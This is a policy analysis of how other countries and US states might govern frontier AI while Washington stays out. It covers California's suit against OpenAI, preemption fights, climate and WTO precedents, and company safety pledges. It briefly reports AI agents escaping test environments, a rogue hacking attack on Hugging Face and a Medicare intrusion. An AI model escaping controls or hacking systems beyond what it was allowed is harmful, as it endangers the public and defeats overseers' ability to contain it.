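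Bonta's office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation and a court order requiring OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its tests, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, the Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

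No court has yet ruled on these claims, and a judgment could take years. But because California is OpenAI's home state, a San Francisco court can order the company to hand over records and change how it tests models internally, which Australia cannot do. Any evidence that becomes public would also help foreign regulators, without their needing an agreement with California.

### How far a state can go in foreign policy

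The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and its Compact Clause requires Congress's consent for any other agreement between a state and a foreign power. Read literally, the clause would require consent even for a memorandum between California and Britain's AI Security Institute. But in *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), a border dispute, the Supreme Court indicated that the clause covers only agreements that increase the states' political power at the federal government's expense. States have since signed hundreds of modest agreements with foreign governments.

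Federal foreign policy can also override a state law. The leading case is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had ordered insurers doing business there to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could make claims. President Bill Clinton had agreed with Germany to handle such claims through a voluntary international commission. The Supreme Court struck down California's law by five votes to four because it interfered with the president's approach, even though his agreements did not expressly override state law.

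SB 53 is also a disclosure law, so the Trump administration could try the same argument. The argument would probably be weak against the current law, which gives foreign governments nothing. Clinton had made agreements with other countries, whereas Trump has rejected global governance in speeches. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court also refused to let President George W. Bush override Texas law with a memorandum, even to carry out an international court's judgment.

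The federal government would have a stronger argument against California if the state began sending incident reports abroad, because its lawyers could say that California was interfering with the incident channel Washington has agreed on with Beijing. California could reduce this risk by adopting the same reporting form as the EU under its own law, without signing anything. Companies would then produce comparable reports, but each government would see only the ones filed with it.

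### Washington's attempts to override state AI laws

Congress has the clearest power to displace state AI laws, but it has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Trump then acted alone. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. The task force cannot cancel a law itself, as Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains, so it has to persuade a judge to do so.

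A lawsuit can put pressure on a state long before it is decided, as the administration's partial success in Colorado shows. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026 to block a state law against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026)). Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The episode is a poor guide to the fate of SB 53, because the federal complaint was about discrimination, not frontier safety.

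In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, but to let them keep enforcing general fraud and consumer protection laws (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026)). That plan would endanger SB 53, while Bonta's consumer protection claim against OpenAI would have a better chance of surviving.

The main bills in the House have become more favorable to the states. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would have required audits of large developers every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act,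 would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand and overriding only weaker ones. Obernolte has not endorsed her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

The technology industry says that 50 sets of rules would raise costs, especially for small businesses. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, gives the example of states that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they need to do it (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This complaint is fair for state technology laws in general but weaker for frontier AI, because the three frontier laws are nearly identical and put most of their duties on very large companies. They also allow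 developers to meet some requirements by following equivalent federal rules, if the federal government adopts any.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills. None of the three speakers at the 1 December panel that Keith describes predicted a comprehensive law within a year. The state laws will therefore probably remain in force through 2027 unless a court strikes them down.

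### The climate precedent

States have stood in for the federal government before. On the day in June 2017 when Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, the governors of California, New York and Washington State founded the U.S. Climate Alliance. It grew to about two dozen states with more than half the country's population. Its members promised to cut emissions in line with the American target, and many cities and companies made similar promises.

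These promises had some effect on expected emissions but did not replace a national policy. In 2018 America's Pledge, a project led by California's governor, Jerry Brown, and the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, estimated that existing policies, promises and market trends would bring national emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2025, short of the national target of 26 to 28%. This was a forecast by supporters, and much of the expected fall came from cheap gas and renewable energy.

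California and the Canadian province of Quebec went beyond promises by linking their carbon markets. Each government limits emissions under its own law and issues allowances, which companies must hand in to cover what they emit. Since 2014 the two have accepted each other's allowances, so a factory in Quebec can use one issued in California.

The first Trump administration sued in October 2019, claiming that the agreement was an illegal treaty or compact and interfered with foreign policy. A federal judge in Sacramento rejected the treaty and compact claims in March 2020 because the agreement left each side in charge of its own programme and free to withdraw. The judge rejected the foreign policy claim that July because the administration had not shown a conflict with a clear foreign policy. The Biden administration dropped the appeal, so no higher court has decided the question.

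The carbon market shared by California and Quebec worked because each government had authority over its own polluters, and linking the two systems gave companies more ways to comply cheaply. Neither government needed Washington's data or permission. The market also survived when Ontario left in 2018, months after joining. But California and Quebec could not limit emissions in Texas, keep the United States in the Paris agreement, or make Washington pay the $2 billion it still owed the UN's Green Climate Fund.

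California has a stronger position in AI than it had on climate. It produces less than 1% of the world's greenhouse gases, but it is home to several of the leading frontier developers. A company can't easily escape SB 53 by moving to Texas, because the law doesn't require a minimum level of activity in California to apply.

Secrecy makes it harder for a state to stand in for the federal government on AI than on climate. Carbon markets rely on emissions data that companies can share without helping an enemy, whereas an AI incident report may describe a working method of attack. The federal government can restrict such information on national security grounds. It can also stop a company from giving foreigners a model, as it did in June 2026, and California could not overrule that order. A state can therefore copy the climate precedent for standards and reporting forms, but not for foreign access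 to unreleased models.

### The Seoul commitments

Companies can offer foreign governments things that an American state cannot, including access to their models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish safety policies before the Paris summit, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

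The companies only partly kept their promise to publish safety information. By the end of 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published frontier safety policy. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety testing. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Because the commitments were voluntary, no foreign government could penalize a company for breaking them.

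The commitments were still useful because they helped make it normal to publish safety policies, which lawmakers could then require. In SB 53, the California Legislature notes that the major developers had already made such policies an industry practice, but that some were not reporting enough. Several companies also accepted similar duties when they signed the EU's code of practice.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

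In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a central safety promise to pause development of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

A reasonable defence of the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the pause may only give the lead to less careful developers. But a rule that lets a company continue whenever its rivals are close is least likely to restrain it during a race, when other governments would most want it to stop.

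SB 53 would not have prevented the change. A developer that breaks its published safety plan risks a fine of up to $1 million, but if it rewrites the plan first, it only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is legally unenforceable. A foreign government that wants a promise to last should put it in a contract, with notice periods and a remedy if the company breaks it, although an American legal order would still override the contract.

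### Outside evaluators and the appeal to the Security Council

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to accept outside evaluators embedded in their operations. Dario Amodei made Anthropic's commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with access to internal models and agent records could see what foreign regulators cannot, and might have noticed the Medicare intrusion before OpenAI did in its own review.

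The evaluators will be of little use to Australia if they report only to the company. On 16 September, OpenAI also published a framework for disclosing incidents, promising to lean towards transparency even when an incident's significance is uncertain. CNA reports that AI companies had often disclosed earlier escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

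A week later, Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. According to *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026), both said that voluntary restraint was not enough. Altman said that a small group of technology executives should not decide the rules, and Amodei called for enforceable global frameworks. Yeni Şafak reports that they also told the Council that no single nation should dominate AI development.

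The two men took some political risk by publicly contradicting their government's opposition to global rules, which makes it harder to dismiss the appeal as public relations. They also had a commercial reason for making it, because a global rule would restrain their competitors too. But neither could commit the United States to anything, and Britain's talks with Washington over access suggest that neither could even guarantee foreign testers access to his own company's new models.

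| Who makes the promise | What it can promise | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| American state | Developers will publish safety plans and report incidents | The state's attorney general, unless Congress or a court overrides the law |
| American state | It will share reports with a foreign government | No foreign court in practice; an American court could block the arrangement |
| American company | It will follow its published safety plan | California's attorney general, but the company can change the plan |
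| American company | A foreign institute can test its unreleased models | The institute, if it has a binding contract and Washington allows access |
| American company | It will pause dangerous development | Normally nobody, if the promise is voluntary |
| US government | All developers in the country will accept tests or limits | Federal agencies and courts, once Congress passes a law |
| US government | It will keep an international agreement on testing or limits | Other members can protest or retaliate, but cannot force it to comply |

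## How can institutions be kept ready for an American return?

Only the federal government can bind every developer in the United States, so other countries would gain a great deal if it rejoined their work on frontier AI. It is unlikely to do so before January 2029, when Trump's term ends. In the meantime they can use a holding arrangement, which keeps an institution working and open to a missing state until that state returns. It can have up to five parts:

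- any state can join later without renegotiating the terms;
- members suspend the clauses that depend on the missing state instead of deleting them;
- experts do technical work separately from political declarations;
- the missing state's agencies and scientists can attend as observers;
- the budget does not depend on the missing state.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) and the Paris climate agreement have both had to cope with American absence, with different results.

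### The WTO's substitute for a court

When one WTO member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel decides the case. The loser could once appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven judges. The United States was the court's main architect (Pelc 2024), but came to believe that the judges were inventing rules no government had agreed to. Appointments need consensus, so the United States could block them alone, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case. On 25 September 2026, it blocked the selection of new judges for the 100th time (McLoone 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

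This weakened the whole system, because a losing country can still block the ruling against it by filing an appeal that nobody will hear. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that the WTO's legal director counted 25 of these "appeals into the void".

In March 2020 sixteen WTO members, counting the EU as one, agreed on a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). WTO rules already let two countries in a dispute choose arbitration, so the founders did not need American consent. They opened the arrangement to every WTO member and stressed in a statement published by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that it was temporary. It ends when the Appellate Body is fully working again.

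According to WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA*, two participants agree at the start of a dispute to send any appeal to arbitration, and the panel then hears the case as usual. A party that wants to appeal asks the panel to suspend its work before publishing its report, and has 20 days to file. Three arbitrators, chosen at random from a pool of ten, must give a binding ruling within 90 days.

By September 2026, the arrangement had 62 members, which accounted for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The member count includes both the EU and each of its 27 countries. China, Japan and Britain belong, but India, South Korea and Indonesia do not. Britain joined in June 2025 because it saw "no immediate prospect of the impasse being resolved", as quoted in IELP Blog's *The UK Joins the MPIA* (2025).

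Arbitrators have decided only two appeals under the arrangement. The first, in December 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. The second, in July 2025, concerned Chinese court orders that stopped European companies from pursuing patent cases abroad, according to *La Unión Europea lidera una iniciativa para sostener el sistema de comercio* in Argentina's La Nación. The EU and Türkiye, which is not a member, also used similar arbitration once.

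The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, thinks the number of appeals is the wrong way to judge the MPIA, because its members have promised not to appeal into the void (EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*). This is reasonable, since a country that expects a binding ruling may settle or accept defeat. Costa Rica, for example, accepted a panel ruling that largely favoured Mexico in a dispute over avocados. An analysis by Pelc, summarised by WTO Plurilaterals, found that members had put up fewer trade barriers against one another, though this may be partly because countries that already got on well were more likely to join.

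The arrangement gives its members no protection against the United States. Brazil belongs to it, but on 24 November 2026 American officials blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on Trump's tariffs. According to Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026), Brazil will get a panel automatically if it asks again on 17 December. But if Brazil wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions.

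The arrangement has not brought the United States back either. The Biden administration kept up the blockade for its whole term, so a change of president was not enough to end it. Okonjo-Iweala said this autumn that talks on reforming the WTO were moving "much more slowly than we'd like", according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026).

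### Out of the Paris Agreement, back in, and out again

The United States returned to the Paris Agreement 107 days after leaving it. Trump announced in June 2017 that the country would leave, but the treaty allowed no country to give notice in its first three years, and notice took another year to take effect. The United States therefore remained a member until 4 November 2020. President Joe Biden accepted the agreement again on his first day in office, and membership resumed on 19 February 2021, according to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

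After the United States first announced that it would leave the Paris climate agreement, other governments kept working on it, and in December 2018, at Katowice, Poland, they adopted most of the detailed rules for carrying it out. But American negotiators were still taking part in the talks and pressed for common reporting rules. Governments did not settle the rules for carbon markets until November 2021, after the United States had returned. The first withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that a treaty can succeed without the United States, though it shows how a long notice period can keep a reluctant member involved.

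Biden could rejoin the Paris Agreement quickly because each country sets its own emissions target, so he had no terms to renegotiate, and because he did not need a Senate vote. Trump could leave just as easily. The UN received his notice on 27 January 2025, and the second US exit took effect a year later (United Nations' *United States of America* (2025)).

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations and treaties, including the UN's climate science panel and the 1992 convention that underlies the Paris Agreement, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). The United States will leave the convention on 27 February 2027 (United Nations' *United States of America* (2026)). Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin both. Lawyers disagree about whether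 the Senate would have to approve the convention again.

### The five parts in AI bodies

Open accession would suit a system for sharing AI incident warnings. A country could join by naming a contact office and accepting the common form, without a vote by existing members. A hostile government could join just as easily, so members could send basic warnings to everyone but share details of an attack method only under separate agreements. They should also make decisions without vetoes, so that a returning United States could not immediately block work done in its absence.

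Members of an AI agreement would suspend duties that need American participation, such as sharing unreleased models or letting inspectors into the largest training sites. This differs from the Pacific trade pact, whose members mostly suspended provisions the United States had wanted. The AI agreement's suspended clauses could take effect once the countries that host most of the world's advanced computing power had joined. This would let negotiators write strong provisions now while acknowledging that they do not work yet.

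Technical work is the easiest part to keep going because the United States still does a lot of it. In May 2026 the American testing centre, CAISI, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. If foreign institutes use definitions and records that match CAISI's, they can compare results with it whenever Washington allows.

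Companies can also keep up common practices without the US government signing on. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on the Hiroshima code of conduct, which is voluntary for AI developers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a framework through which developers report on how they follow the code. Brookings notes that a second version is on the way.

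A technical purpose offers limited protection against American withdrawal. Trump pulled the United States out of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change even though the panel only reviews research and makes no rules. The AI safety institutes should therefore each keep copies of shared tools and test records, and make sure that no essential task depends on a single American office.

Observer status lets people stay in touch with an institution that their government will not join. A body for incident reports could invite CAISI staff, American scientists and officials from California's emergency services office, which receives reports from frontier developers. Observers should not vote, and they should leave when members discuss secrets or negotiating positions. Independent scientists and state officials are the most important observers when relations are bad, because the White House can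 forbid federal employees to attend.

The WTO case shows why participants should provide the money. In 2020 American officials wrote to the WTO's director-general to oppose using its budget and staff for the interim arrangement. According to IELP Blog's *Who's Going To Pay For Supporting The MPIA?* (2020), they argued that countries that wanted separate support staff should pay for them. Third World Network's *TWN Info Service on WTO and Trade Issues* (2020) quotes them accusing the arrangement of "faux Appellate Body authority". Their argument about money was reasonable, and AI bodies can avoid the same dispute by charging members directly. A small office for the institutes' network would cost little compared with Britain's own institute. If the United States returned, its contribution could pay for extra projects rather than essential salaries.

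### Did softer names keep American officials involved?

The Trump administration took "safety" out of the name of the American AI institute in June 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The international network of AI institutes dropped the word from its own name that December. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, also removed it from the name of a consortium that had brought together more than 280 organisations, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026).

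The United States stayed in the network for almost eleven months of Trump's term while the network still had "safety" in its name, which suggests that the new name was not essential to keeping the country in. The change may have helped CAISI's staff defend their involvement at home, but nobody can show that CAISI would have left without it.

The renamed bodies still do some safety work. NIST's consortium still has a group on chemical and biological security, though it now also promotes American AI. In the network, Canada's institute has published advice on how much evaluators should disclose. AISI reports that the advice generally favors openness but recommends secrecy about data on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Institutes would not need this advice if they had abandoned these subjects. The main drawback of the change is that the network no longer has an explicit aim of reducing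 harm, so a member that wants to drop work on dangerous capabilities can more easily justify doing so.

Changes to political texts have required larger concessions. The Bletchley Declaration described catastrophic risks, while MeriTalk reports that the New Delhi Declaration stresses the security of AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. The United States signed the New Delhi Declaration, which might suggest that removing frontier safety was a condition of its signature.

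The Paris statement is evidence against that explanation, because the United States refused to sign it even though it said almost nothing about frontier safety. If the United States objects mainly to obligations and new institutions, as its other choices suggest, governments could have offered a voluntary text that still mentioned loss of control and biological weapons, and they may have dropped those risks unnecessarily.

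### Wait for Washington, or go ahead?

One argument for waiting is that governments change. Biden brought the United States back into the Paris Agreement within a month of taking office, and his administration helped found the network of AI institutes. A Democratic president in 2029 might resume that work. An agreement that included the United States would cover most leading developers, while one without it might cover very few. Institutions are also slow to rebuild, so if other countries adopted rules that clashed with American law, they might need years to renegotiate them.

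But some American objections come from both parties, as the WTO blockade shows. In December 2021 Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said she had serious concerns about how the EU's new digital laws would affect American technology companies. A new president may therefore return to joint testing but still oppose foreign rules for OpenAI.

Frontier models also change much faster than US administrations. The real attack on Hugging Face came only about three months after AISI reported the first completed simulated attack. The next presidential term begins in January 2029, more than two years from now, and by then there may be dangers that nobody has drafted rules for.

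Waiting for the United States can weaken a text as well as delay it. In the last hours of the Paris climate conference in 2015, governments changed "shall" to "should" in a sentence on rich countries' emissions targets. American officials feared that a binding target would need the Senate's approval, which President Barack Obama could not get. The other countries accepted weaker wording for a member that has since left twice, though the change also allowed Obama to join and Biden to return. But the Americans in Paris were negotiating and could offer something in exchange, whereas governments that weaken a draft for an absent country get nothing in return and can only guess what it would accept.

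A return may also be short, because if a president can join with a signature, the next one can leave the same way. An act of Congress or a contract would be harder to undo, and a one-year notice period would at least give other members time to copy data and replace staff.

### A worked example

Suppose a group of countries is ready at the start of 2027 to launch an agreement on testing and incident reports. The group can go ahead then or wait until 2029 for the United States. The numbers below are all invented. The agreement prevents 2 units of harm a year without the United States and 10 with it. If the group waits and the United States still stays out, the group starts without it in 2029.

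| | Go ahead in 2027 | Wait until 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented in 2027–2028 | 4 | 0 |
| Harm prevented in 2029–2032 if the United States joins | 40 | 40 |
| Harm prevented in 2029–2032 if it stays out | 8 | 8 |
| Chance that it joins in 2029 | 35% | 40% |
| Expected total | 4 + (0.35 × 40) + (0.65 × 8) = 23.2 | (0.40 × 40) + (0.60 × 8) = 20.8 |

Going ahead is better here, even though it makes an American return slightly less likely. This holds whether or not a return is likely. If the chance of a return were 5% after going ahead and 10% otherwise, the totals would be 13.6 and 11.2, so going ahead would still be better by 2.4 units.

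Whether to wait for the United States or go ahead without it depends on how much going ahead reduces the chance of its return. Going ahead gains 4 units in the first two years, while an American return is worth 32 units (40 minus 8). Waiting is therefore better only if going ahead would lower the chance of a return by more than 4 ÷ 32, or 12.5 percentage points.

This threshold also depends on other assumptions. If the United States joined in 2029 but left after two years, its return would be worth only 16 units, and the threshold would rise to 25 points. Rapid progress in AI could raise or lower it. The threshold would also be 25 points if harm before 2029 were twice as important, perhaps because it could not be undone. It would fall to about 6 points if models became so dangerous that preventing harm after 2029 mattered twice as much, because American participation in those years would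 be worth more.

The two precedents give little evidence that going ahead without the United States drives it away. Continued work on the Paris Agreement did not stop Biden from rejoining, and the United States was blocking the appointment of WTO judges before the interim arrangement existed. A working institution may even make a return more likely, but a good substitute may also reduce the pressure on everyone to fix the original problem. Two cases are too few to estimate the size of either effect.

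Shared tests and incident warnings seem unlikely to lower the chance of an American return by more than 12.5 points, because they put few demands on American companies. A much smaller drop could matter for limits on frontier development. Suppose such limits prevented only 0.25 units a year without the United States and 10 with it. Starting early would then gain half a unit, while an American return would gain 39. Going ahead would be a mistake if it lowered the chance of a return by 1.3 points or more. Governments could still negotiate the limits but suspend them until the United States joined.
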